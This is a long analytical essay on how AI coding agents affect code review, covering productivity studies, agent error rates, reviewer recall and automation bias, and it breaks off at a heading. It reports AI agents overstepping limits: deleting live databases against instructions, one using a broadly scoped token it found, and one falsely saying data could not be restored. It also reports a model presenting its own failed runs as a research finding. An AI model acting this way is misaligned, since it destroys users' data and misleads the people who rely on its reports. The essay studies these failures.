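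Review slowed down, with the time from opening a pull request to its approval rising by 56.1%. Changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, the review itself took 58.5% longer, and reviewers left 38.6% more comments on each change. In the simple queueing model, a rise in utilisation from 80% to about 86% is enough to lengthen the wait by that much, which would leave the typical firm's queue more crowded but far from growing without limit.

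Firms also moved people towards review. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. Because the number of pull requests rose by 35.7%, review labour per pull request rose by only about 6%, although the estimates are uncertain enough that the true figure could be quite different. If it is roughly right, most of the extra 58.5% is probably not reading time. Changes go back to their authors more often, and everyone then waits for the next round.

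People who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews, which is why Woodruff thinks firms cannot get enough review capacity just by hiring. It also makes the single-reviewer formula more realistic than it looks, because a team of ten may have ten separate queues.

Two weaknesses affect the findings on review time. Firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than average, and something other than the agents may have slowed review. One of the 21 engineers Chen and Stratton interviewed said their company had suffered outages from AI-generated code and now required a senior engineer to approve all of it. If a firm introduces such a rule soon after adopting agents, this method counts the resulting delay as an effect of the agents. A firm deciding how much to review would want to separate the delay it chose from the delay caused by the volume of code.

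### From lines of code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier, because many developers who now appear not to use AI use it privately. With this method, other changes between the two years could look like effects of AI. To test for this, they applied the same method to coding tools without AI as a placebo, and compared their results for autocomplete, the oldest kind of AI tool, with an earlier field experiment.

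Developers who had adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code as before. They made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of edits) and opened 2.5 times as many pull requests. But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published only 1.3 times as many releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by weak links. Each stage of production combines what the stage before delivers with human effort, and plenty of one makes up poorly for a lack of the other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two. This means that if human effort becomes 1% more expensive relative to the AI's output, producers shift the proportions in which they use them by only 0.25%. In the standard formula for such a process, with AI output X and human effort H weighted equally,

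output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If X and H both start at 1 and the AI's output then doubles, the total rises by 21%. If the AI's output grows without limit, the total still rises by only 26%. The equal weights are illustrative, but any weights would leave a ceiling that only more or better human effort can raise.

These figures reflect more than code review. The biggest drop, from 17.3 times as many lines to 2.5 times as many pull requests, comes before a second person has to approve anything, and much of it may only mean that agents write verbose code. The steps between pull request and release include review, but also testing, deciding what is worth publishing, and waiting until there is enough for a new version.

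The headline comparison of 180% with 30% also mixes two sets of tools. The 180% rise in commits includes the effect of autonomous agents, while the 30% rise in releases comes only from autocomplete (10%) and interactive agents (20%). Demirer and colleagues did not calculate an effect of autonomous agents on releases because those agents cannot publish software themselves, as Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* The 30% therefore leaves out any extra releases that people make because of autonomous agents.

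Faster review would not remove every limit either, because some new software lacks users. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps overall since mid-2025 but no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months. The share of new apps that reached hardly anyone rose.

### Randomised trials of individual tasks

Neither of these studies assigned AI tools at random, but a METR trial did. Between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). People still quote the trial, although it is now mostly of historical interest.

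Even that number depends on how the data are analysed. Lijo reanalysed the 246 tasks and got a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on the averaging method, and 34% without adjusting for the possibility that one group got harder tasks by chance. Developers did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so nobody can say how often AI helped. Lijo shows that the data are consistent with AI helping on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

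METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had been in the first trial, tasks now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). In February 2026, Becker and colleagues called these results an unreliable signal and said they would change the study's design.

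The trial ran into trouble because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and the lower pay probably made that worse. Between 30% and 50% of those asked said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, and one participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done that way. The trial therefore lost the people and tasks that AI helped most, so Becker and colleagues think the true speed-up was probably larger. Time also became hard to measure, because developers worked on something else while an agent ran. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimates a speed-up of 20% after allowing for the missing tasks and developers, using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a high estimate.

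A newer pilot avoids the refusals by giving everyone AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the pilot compares two models, it doesn't measure the speed-up over working without AI. The task was also unusually easy to check, since most of the result could be measured by timing the program. The gain may be smaller where someone has to read the code to know whether it is right.

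All these trials leave a gap in the evidence on review, because they time the work and a developer can always save time by checking less. In METR's follow-up, some participants said that the quality of their code or the number of tests they wrote differed depending on whether they had AI. Lijo suggests reporting how much time a team would have to lose to each escaped defect to cancel out a tool's time saving. A tool that saves 18 minutes a task but lets through three extra defects per hundred tasks saves time overall only if the team loses less than 600 minutes to each escaped defect. The example team puts that loss at 3,030 minutes, so the tool would lose it about 73 minutes a task while appearing to save 18.

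More studies won't settle the matter if each measures something different. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) reviewed the research on AI coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes. A typical study used five of them. The review concludes that the assistants can help, but no simple answer holds across settings.

### Is slow review a waste or a filter?

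People draw opposite lessons from slow review. Newman and colleagues quote StrongDM, a software company whose instructions to its agents forbid humans to review code. They contrast these instructions with guidelines from Debian, a large open-source project, and OWASP, a software security organisation, which require human review of every change.

Woodruff makes the best argument that review works, having written a few days earlier that most teams under pressure turn it into a rubber stamp. Chen and Stratton's November figures changed Woodruff's mind. They show more pull requests, of lower quality, but a much smaller increase in finished work and no significant change in bug reports per developer. Woodruff infers that the difference comes from reviewers catching bad changes and sending them back.

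The figures fit this reading well. If pull requests per developer rose by about a third while bug reports stayed level, there were about a quarter fewer bug reports for each pull request. The August version contained a further clue, according to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article. Reviewers requested nearly twice as many changes per pull request, although pull requests had not grown. That points to worse drafts rather than longer ones. (At Newman and colleagues' company, by contrast, 60% of respondents said they met oversized changes more often than before.) There is certainly something for reviewers to catch, since even after merging, agents' changes need fixes at 1.62 times the odds of human ones, as Barnett (2026) reports in *Who Finishes the Job?*

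But steady bug reports do not prove that human review kept them steady. By November, 79.1% of the firms had also adopted AI review tools, and agents may write more tests than people do. Jira bug counts also exclude faults that nobody has noticed yet, and give a misspelt button the same weight as a night-long outage. Woodruff points out that the paper contains no data on incidents.

Review has become less thorough in some settings. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 open-source developers before and after their projects began using agents. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. The same happened in projects without agent activity, so Awan attributes this to wider changes in how people develop software. Some developers in those projects may have used AI without leaving a trace, so the comparison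 may understate the agents' effect. At Newman and colleagues' company, 47% of respondents said they more often reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted to, while 19% said they did so less often. One interviewee said that hurried authors want approval rather than a review.

Waiting times are the best evidence for the argument that review is a waste, because a change gets no safer while it waits for a reviewer. In Chen and Stratton's data, that wait grew by about 60%. Pipeline Mag's article describes a junior engineer whose only authorised reviewer looked at the work about once a week. The waste in that case came from the queue, and a second authorised reviewer would remove most of it without anyone reviewing less.

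Opinion surveys don't help much in deciding between the two. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a poll of 377 engineers and managers in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the poll. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) describes a survey for Undo, which sells debugging tools, that found the main bottleneck was debugging, understanding and maintaining code.

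Chen and Stratton, Demirer and colleagues, and METR all measured the effects of introducing AI tools. None of them varied how long people review, so their results don't show what the last ten minutes of a review are worth. A firm could find out fairly cheaply by randomly assigning some of its low-risk changes to shorter reviews and counting the defects that turn up afterwards.

The pressure to speed up review will grow. In Chen and Stratton's five-year simulation, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its present pace, and by 341.4% if it speeds up as fast as coding does. These projections are highly uncertain, but Woodruff expects every executive to ask about the gap between the two figures. Woodruff worries that a firm can close it either by making code easier to understand or by approving code that nobody has understood, and that the time to approval falls equally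 in both cases.

Suppose the example team cuts its reviews from 34.5 minutes per change to 22.5. The review log would show the same drop whether reviewers found defects faster or stopped looking earlier. If defects took half as long to find, the monthly total would fall from 851 hours to 524. If reviewers stopped earlier, eleven defects would escape instead of five, and the total would rise to about 958 hours.

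## How often agents' changes are wrong, and how much harm the errors do

The example team's figures are based on an assumed error rate of 5% and an assumed loss of 3,030 minutes for each defect that escapes. Published error rates for coding agents range from about 3% to more than 50%, mainly because studies count different things.

### Which error rate belongs in the formula

People use "error rate" to mean how often any one of several things happens to an agent's changes. A change can fail the project's tests, or pass them and still be wrong. The project's maintainers (the people who decide what goes into it) can reject the change, or merge it and later revert or fix it. Occasionally, a merged change causes an incident such as an outage.

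In the formula, q is the share of changes that still contain a defect that matters when they reach a reviewer. Most headline scores count test failures, which are a poor guide to q because the agent usually deals with them before anyone looks at the change. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of 500 real issues from open-source projects, each with tests that a correct fix should pass. The best models in early 2025 solved 40% to 52% of these issues, according to METR (2026), but this doesn't mean that half of the changes reviewers saw were broken.

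Maintainers' rejection rates tend to overstate q because many rejections concern style. Rates of reverts and later fixes understate it because they leave out defects that reviewers caught and defects nobody has noticed yet. The share of test-passing changes that are wrong is the closest match to q, since those are the errors left for a reviewer to find.

### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

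Researchers find such errors by writing stronger tests for problems that agents have supposedly solved. *SWE-ABS* (2026) does this for SWE-bench Verified. It first identifies the code that a fix affects and generates tests for the parts that the original tests never ran. Then it creates plausible but faulty fixes that pass the existing tests, and writes new tests to catch them.

*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of this research, reports that the stronger tests rejected 19.8% of the top 30 agents' patches that had passed the original tests (2,184 of 11,041). Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, counted all 39 agents in the same data and got 18.6% (2,682 of 14,446). *SWE-Proof* (2026) used an auditor that tried to write a test the official fix would pass and the agent's patch would fail. The auditor overturned 26.8%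 of passing patches. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two older, lower estimates: 12.75% of all patches from an early GPT-4 agent, and 7.8% of passing patches from three later systems. The increase probably has more to do with researchers searching harder for errors than with agents getting worse.

But a patch that fails a stronger test isn't always wrong, because the tests derive from the official fix and a bug often has more than one good fix. SWE-ABS inspected all 500 tasks, found 53 whose new tests depended on peculiarities of the official fix, and revised or removed them. The original tests have similar faults. Experienced engineers examined 138 of the 500 tasks for OpenAI and found tests that required one particular implementation or something not mentioned in the issue.

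Shen and colleagues found the same problem after the SWE-ABS team's corrections. They took 60 patches for Django, a Python web framework, that had failed only the stronger tests, and 30 that had passed both sets, and rechecked every label by hand with help from AI. Eight of the 60 were correct, and in seven of these the failing test checked a detail such as the name of a helper function or the wording of a message. Three of the 30 that had passed were wrong. An AI model then classified 32 of the 55 wrong patches in total as cases where the issue may not require what the failing test checks.

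That leaves 23 clear cases, a little over a third of the original 60. If the same proportion held for all the patches that failed stronger tests, about 7% of passing patches would be clearly wrong instead of 18.6%. The sample comes from one project, and some of the disputed patches would still annoy users, so the true figure for these agents is probably between 7% and 19%. SWE-ABS appeared in March 2026, so its patches come from models older than today's.

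### What maintainers would merge

METR asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers treated them like real pull requests, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. After adjusting for that acceptance rate, METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

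A rejected patch does not necessarily contain an error, since current maintainers accepted only 68% of the human code that their projects had previously accepted. Their reasons for rejecting the AI patches ranged from failing to solve the problem or breaking something else to verbose code that ignored the project's conventions. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality. METR notes that the agents had one attempt each, whereas a human developer would normally revise the patch after feedback. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the test, is more than a year old.

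For current models, the closest evidence to a maintainer's verdict comes from Epoch AI, a research group that grades AI on the group's own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe an earlier round in *We tried to automate Epoch*, in which the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the items on Epoch's grading lists. Hong and colleagues say Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if a person had submitted it, so the remaining 35% is not the share of changes that would be wrong. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low in an experiment on other AI models, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models, which a reader who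 saw only the write-up could easily have believed.

Epoch's tasks include graphic design and research planning as well as coding, and the models did better on clearly defined tasks. Epoch dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right the first time.

### Fixes and reverts after merging

Several studies follow agents' changes in real projects using AIDev, a public collection of GitHub pull requests. Most of its data run from December 2024 to July 2025, so the agents in them are at least 16 months old. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) counted how many changes projects merged. Kraishan's *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) looked for reverts in the 90 days after merging, and Barnett looked for fixes within 30 days.

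| Author of the change | Merged | Reverted within 90 days | Fixed within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 82.6% | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 10.5% | 3.2% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 14.5% | 3.7% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.0% | 12.5% | 3.5% |
| Humans | 76.4% | 11.5% | 2.3% |

(The human merge rate comes from Kraishan's sample. The human fix rate covers a slightly shorter period, in which the agents' combined rate was 3.7%. Claude Code's fix rate represents two fixes among 63 changes.)

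Codex looks best when judged by merges and reverts, and worst when judged by fixes. Much of this probably comes from the way Kraishan detected reverts. For each merged change, Kraishan searched the later history of the file it altered most for commits whose messages indicated a revert. This method can count reverts of other edits to the same file, and it misses rewrites whose commit messages don't mention a revert. Differences between projects may also skew the comparison with humans. All the human changes came from 810 projects, but only 9,750 of the 33,596 agent changes came from those same projects, so Codex may have worked in projects where people revert less.

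Barnett's method is stricter. It first found that 22.9% of merged agent changes were followed by a bug fix that touched one of the same files. People and an AI judge then read those fixes and kept only the ones that corrected something the original change had introduced. That left 4.5% of changes, or about 4.1% after allowing for the judge's mistakes, so loose matching can inflate an error rate about fivefold. Barnett also found that agents' changes had 1.62 times the odds of needing a fix that humans' changes did. This finding deserves more trust than Kraishan's ranking because it compares agents with humans inside the same projects. Half of the fixes arrived within a week, and the agent that had made the original change wrote 69.6% of them.

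A high merge rate is even weaker evidence of correctness. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) reports that the median merged agent change had waited 0.03 hours, or less than two minutes, which is hardly enough time to read it. Barnett cites a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review. Rejection isn't a reliable sign of error either. Barnett also cites a study in which only 35.7% of rejected agent changes were clear failures by the agent. In some of the others, somebody else had already fixed the issue.

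These figures give a rough estimate of q for the agents of 2025. Projects did not merge 28.5% of agents' changes. If 35.7% of those were clear failures, such failures made up about 10% of all changes. About 4% of the 71.5% that projects merged needed a fix, which adds another 3 percentage points, for a total of about 13%. This estimate combines several samples, counts some changes that failed their tests or were still open, and leaves out defects that took longer than a month to surface. However, it is in the middle of the benchmark range of 7% to 19%.

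With q at 13%, the example team's best review time would be 49 minutes instead of 34.5. Today's agents are better than those of 2025, so 5% is a reasonable guess for a team that uses them. If q is actually 13%, a team that assumes 5% loses about 10 minutes per change.

### Why an average misleads

Whether agents appear to do better or worse than humans can depend on which projects they work in. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) studied changes to the files that set up servers, networks and permissions. Projects merged 87.4% of the changes that agents had made without disclosure and 78.9% of human ones. But within the same project, the agents' changes were 4 percentage points less likely to be merged than human ones.

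Agents can have a higher overall merge rate than people, even if every project merges people's changes more often, when agents contribute mostly to lenient projects. Suppose a lenient project merges 95% of human changes and 91% of agents', while a strict one merges 60% and 56%. If agents send 90% of their changes to the lenient project and people split theirs evenly, the overall merge rate is 87.5% for agents and 77.5% for people. A team that relies on an error rate from other people's projects can be misled in the same way.

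Larger changes are also more likely to need a fix. Barnett found that within a project, a merged change with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing one. In Kraishan's data, 9.5% of Claude Code's changes contained a suspicious security pattern, such as a password written into the code, compared with 4.6% of human changes. But Claude Code's median change was 495 lines long, compared with 52 for humans, and Kraishan warns that the study can't fully separate the effect of the agent from the effect of size.

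Merge rates also vary with the kind of task. Projects merged 57% of agents' changes meant to make software faster, compared with 65% of humans'. For bug fixes, *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) found an overall merge rate of 65.0%, ranging from 81.6% for Codex to about 42% for Copilot. People choose which agent to use and what to give it, rather than assigning tasks at random, so an agent can look reliable because it gets only easy work.

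A team that relies on an average error rate will also divide its review time badly. Suppose 800 of the example team's monthly changes are routine, with an error rate of 1%, and 200 are difficult, with a rate of 21%. The average is still 5%, but the best review length is now about 10 minutes for a routine change and 56 minutes for a difficult one. The monthly total falls from 851 hours to about 600, and five defects still escape. The team gets this saving only if it can tell the two kinds of change apart before reviewing them.

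### From a misplaced button to lost data

The downstream cost c is an average over defects that do very different amounts of harm. Defects in an online shop might range as follows.

| Severity | Example | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic fault | A button covers some text | Someone corrects it when convenient |
| Wrong result | A discount applies twice | The team fixes the code, then finds and corrects the affected orders |
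| Outage | Nobody can pay for three hours | The team restores the previous version, but some sales are gone |
| Recoverable data loss | An agent deletes the order records | The team restores a backup and re-enters whatever came after it |
| Irreversible harm | The records have no backup, or customers' details leak | Nothing brings the data back or makes it secret again |

Most defects are probably near the top of this table, but one at the bottom can do more harm than hundreds of them. Severity often depends on what the agent has permission to reach and whether a backup survives, rather than on the mistake itself, as several real incidents show. A command that empties a database takes a few minutes to fix on a test copy, but may put the company out of business if it runs on the live one. Because the command is the same in both cases, a reviewer who reads only the code may not see the danger.

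### Four incidents

In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, a company that hosts software projects, deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr. Lemkin had instructed the agent not to change anything, but no technical barrier kept it away from the live data. The agent wrote that restoring the earlier version was impossible, but Lemkin tried it and got the data back.

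The second incident happened at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in December 2025, and its cause is disputed. According to a Financial Times report summarised by Reuters, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system that customers used was down for 13 hours. Amazon blamed user error, specifically a role with misconfigured access, and said the same thing could have happened with any tool or a manual action. The outage affected Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon says no customers contacted it about the outage.

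These two accounts could both be true, since the agent may have chosen a destructive step that the role wrongly allowed. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests that such access did not always require a second person's approval. The Financial Times also reported a second AWS outage, but Amazon calls that claim entirely false. According to Last Week in AWS, a blog by a commentator on the company, Amazon published another rebuttal on 11 March 2026, about incidents on its shopping site. The December outage of Cost Explorer is therefore the only one of these incidents that Amazon and the Financial Times agree took place at AWS.

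The best-documented case of 2026 came in April, when an agent deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* relays the account of the company's founder, Jeremy Crane. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, gives the account of the hosting company, Railway. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on something unrelated when it decided that deleting a storage volume would help. It found an access token (a stored key that lets programs give commands to Railway) on the user's machine and sent a single deletion command.

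At least three protections were missing. The token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offered tokens limited to one project. Deletions made through Railway's website could be undone for 48 hours, but those sent by a program took effect at once. The command also removed the backups from view, so Crane believed they were gone. PocketOS was down for 30 hours. Railway then recovered all the data, and Tom's Hardware quotes Crane confirming this. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to deletions sent by programs.

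The Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, July 2026) describes a later case that ended worse, in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live system for the test system and destroyed the database. The developer had not restricted the agent's permissions, and backups restored only part of the data.

As far as these accounts show, all four agents did the damage by acting directly on live systems, not through pull requests, so code review would not have caught it. A team that adds such losses to c will therefore overestimate what review saves. Only losses from merged code, such as the outages one engineer described to Chen and Stratton, belong in c.

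### Why incident lists cannot give a rate

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, a company that sells data security, lists 188 cases in which AI agents did harm without any attacker. These cases can't be used to calculate a reliable rate of harm per change, because they concern AI agents in general, many of which never open a pull request, and nobody knows how many changes or commands the agents carried out in the period when the cases occurred. Dividing 188 by the 110 million agent-drafted pull requests that GitHub counted in September 2026 would therefore give an almost meaningless rate of one incident for every 585,000 changes.

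No one knows how many incidents stay private, either. The PocketOS case became public because its founder wrote a long post about it. A company that restores its database before customers notice has good reason not to disclose the incident. If only one incident in a thousand becomes public, the same division gives one in 585. Dramatic cases also get more attention than dull ones, so a list of public incidents will make the typical incident look worse than it is, even though the list leaves most incidents out.

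Entries in incident lists can be wrong. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, records "significant data loss", although Railway recovered all the data. Someone compiling a list would also have to decide whether to include Amazon's outage, and Amazon and the Financial Times would disagree about that.

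Lists of incidents are useful for learning what can go wrong and which protections were missing. To estimate how often things go wrong, a team has to record its own incidents and near misses, along with how many changes its agents made and how often the agents accessed live systems.

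## How many errors human reviewers catch

So far, we have assumed that the example team's reviewers have a search time (κ) of 15 minutes, which means they find 90% of the defects in a 34.5-minute review, and that they would find nearly all of them if they kept reading. In recent experiments, people caught roughly 40% to 50% of the errors, and more than nine in ten people missed one particular planted defect.

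Measuring recall (d), the share of existing defects that a review finds, requires knowing how many defects existed. Michael Fagan, who introduced formal code inspection in the 1970s, compared the defects found by inspection with all the defects anyone found in the product. Inspection found 82% of them, according to *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020). This method overstates recall because it leaves out defects that nobody ever noticed. Fagan's inspections also followed a rigid procedure, unlike a review in which one engineer reads a diff between other tasks.

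A team can roughly estimate what share of defects its reviewers catch by having two people review the same changes separately. If the second reviewer finds ten defects, and the first found six of those ten, the first reviewer catches about 60% of defects. The estimate is too high if both find the same easy defects and miss the same hard ones.

### Experiments with planted defects

Researchers usually plant the defects so they know the total. In *First Come First Served* (2022), 106 people reviewed a change that contained two defects. Of these reviewers, 52 found one of the defects and 50 found the other, an average recall of 48%, and 30 found neither. Reviewers who found one defect were about as likely as the rest to find the other. The cost formula assumes this independence when a change contains several defects.

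*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to present conditions. In it, 36 people each used a coding agent to write six short Python functions. In two of the six, the agent's code was wrong but passed the automatic checks. The instructions had warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on the others.

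These times give a rough estimate of κ, which under the exponential detection law is the total time spent divided by the number of defects found. About 552 minutes for 28 defects gives a κ of 20 minutes. The total includes time spent instructing the agent and repairing the code, so the search itself was quicker. If those jobs took three minutes per task, κ would be 12 minutes. The example team's 15 minutes is therefore a fair guess for a single function, but probably too short for a pull request that touches several files.

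Success rates varied widely by task and programming skill. Participants resolved the defect in 75% of attempts at the easiest task and 8% at the hardest. Self-described beginners succeeded in 17% of attempts, intermediate programmers in 39% and advanced ones in 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports a similar figure for a smaller unit of code. In the study, 86 Python programmers judged AI-written assertions, which are statements in a program about what must be true at a given point. They recognized 74% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect, and they were about equally confident in both cases.

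### Longer changes and the comments they attract

The order of the files affects which defects reviewers find. *First Come First Served* put each of its two defects first for some reviewers and last for others. Reviewers found one defect 61% of the time when it came first and 36% of the time when it came last. They found the other 52% and 43% of the time, a difference that could be chance. Most of the code in a long change comes late in the order, where reviewers are more likely to miss defects, which fits the general finding that people review small changes more effectively than large ones.

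In the example, suppose that doubling the length of a change doubles the search time to 30 minutes. A reviewer who still stops after 34.5 minutes finds 68% of defects instead of 90%. The best review time rises to 48 minutes, but a reviewer who takes that long still misses twice as many defects as in the shorter change.

Field data support this. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared 516 reviews in the Chromium OS project that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one. The researchers selected reviews by outcome, so these numbers don't show what share of defects reviewers catch. Longer reviews were more likely to catch the defect. Reviews were less likely to catch it if the change spanned more directories or the reviewer had done more reviews in total. The last result is odd if reviewing improves with practice. The researchers suspect fatigue, though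 busy reviewers may also get the hardest changes.

According to the summary in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, the 385 developers in the experiment *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Labelling a revision as human or AI work made no statistically supported difference.

A team cannot measure the share of errors its reviewers catch by counting their comments, because most comments are about something else. Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026), in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, classified a sample of human comments on agents' pull requests from before August 2025. Between 53% and 59% concerned maintainability, and only 18% to 25% concerned something that didn't work. The ranges cover a project's main contributors and its occasional ones. Earlier studies found the same emphasis in reviews of human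 code. Maintainability comments are useful, but the time spent on them isn't spent finding malfunctions. Of the 6,819 accepted changes in the data, only 1,501 had any review comments. The others may have needed none, or may not have been reviewed.

### Reading code that someone else wrote

People who write code usually remember where they guessed, but a reviewer of an agent's code has to work out where the agent might have guessed. Many of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants failed to do this.

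One of their tasks was a function that adds up a member's charges, which can be approved, refunded or cancelled. The planted defect ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example doesn't reveal this, and neither does a test with a cancelled charge. A test with one charge and an equal refund does, because the balance should be zero.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the compulsory check, but in 23 cases they did only generic checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and in five of those they looked at the evidence and didn't see the problem. Participants who missed a defect were usually still confident, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

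Reviewers say they are more demanding than this. In the survey behind *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 55% said that reasoning through the critical cases themselves was sufficient evidence to approve an AI-written change, while 28.5% said the same of a human-written one. Reasoning through critical cases is the right way to look for the refund defect. But the survey results are self-reports, and the experiment suggests that many reviewers do less than they say.

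Feedback may help reviewers catch more errors. Participants in a study by Dissanayake and colleagues resolved 28% of defects in their first three tasks. They were then shown how their solutions had done, and they resolved 51% in the next three. They did not check more often in the second round, but they were better at choosing what to check. Some of the gain may come from practice, or from learning that the exercise contained traps, as one participant said in an interview. Reviewers at work rarely get such feedback, since someone else may find a missed defect months later.

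### Why recall may fall as agents improve

Airport screeners and radiologists spend most of their time looking at images with nothing wrong in them. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested how this affects accuracy by asking volunteers to search cluttered images for a particular kind of object. The volunteers missed about 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, and about 30% when 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. People who seldom find anything stop searching sooner and become more inclined to answer "nothing there".

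Code reviewers face the same conditions. When the agent's error rate is 5%, the example team's reviewers find a defect about once every 13 hours of reading. If the rate falls to 1% and they shorten their reviews as the formula recommends, they find one about every 35 hours. The remaining defects are probably also harder to spot, because better agents and tests remove the obvious ones first.

Reviewers also raise false alarms. The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study objected to 49% of the incorrect assertions and 26% of the correct ones. If half of all assertions were wrong, about two in three of their objections would be justified. If 5% were wrong, fewer than one in ten would be. Reviewers who repeatedly find that their objections were mistaken will raise fewer of them, including fewer valid ones.

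Some decline in recall is sensible as defects become rarer. In the cost formula, the best review catches 90% of defects when the agent's defect rate is 5%, and half when it is 1%. But reviewers may give up earlier than the losses justify, perhaps without noticing.

Even then, a better agent usually leaves a team better off. In 1,000 of Wolfe's images, the volunteers would miss 35 objects when objects were common and 3 when they were rare. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study missed 61% of defects. At that rate, a team with 50 defects a month would let about 30 through. If a better agent cut the defects to ten a month, only ten would get through even if reviewers missed them all.

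A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without looking for evidence against it. Much of the evidence comes from outside programming. Jarmak cites a study of pathologists by Rosbach and colleagues in which time pressure made automation-bias errors more severe but no more frequent. Jarmak also describes a 199-person experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. Measures that forced people to think before accepting an AI's answer, such as requiring them to give their own answer first, reduced overreliance, while explanations did not. Participants liked the most effective measures least, so busy teams may not keep using them.

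Studies have only partly demonstrated automation bias for code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which AI-written reviews drew expert developers' attention towards different parts of the code. The developers found more minor issues but no more serious ones, and saved no time. The study shows that an AI can steer a reviewer's attention, which is only one part of automation bias.

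Dissanayake and colleagues found a hint that vigilance fades quickly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task where the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, and overall, detection was no better after a visible failure than before one. A direct test would give reviewers the same defects in different streams of changes, with half the changes faulty in one stream and one in a hundred in another. No such test seems to exist yet for code review, and *Who Pays the Review Cost?* lists automation bias and fatigue among the subjects that need controlled studies.

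### What permission prompts show

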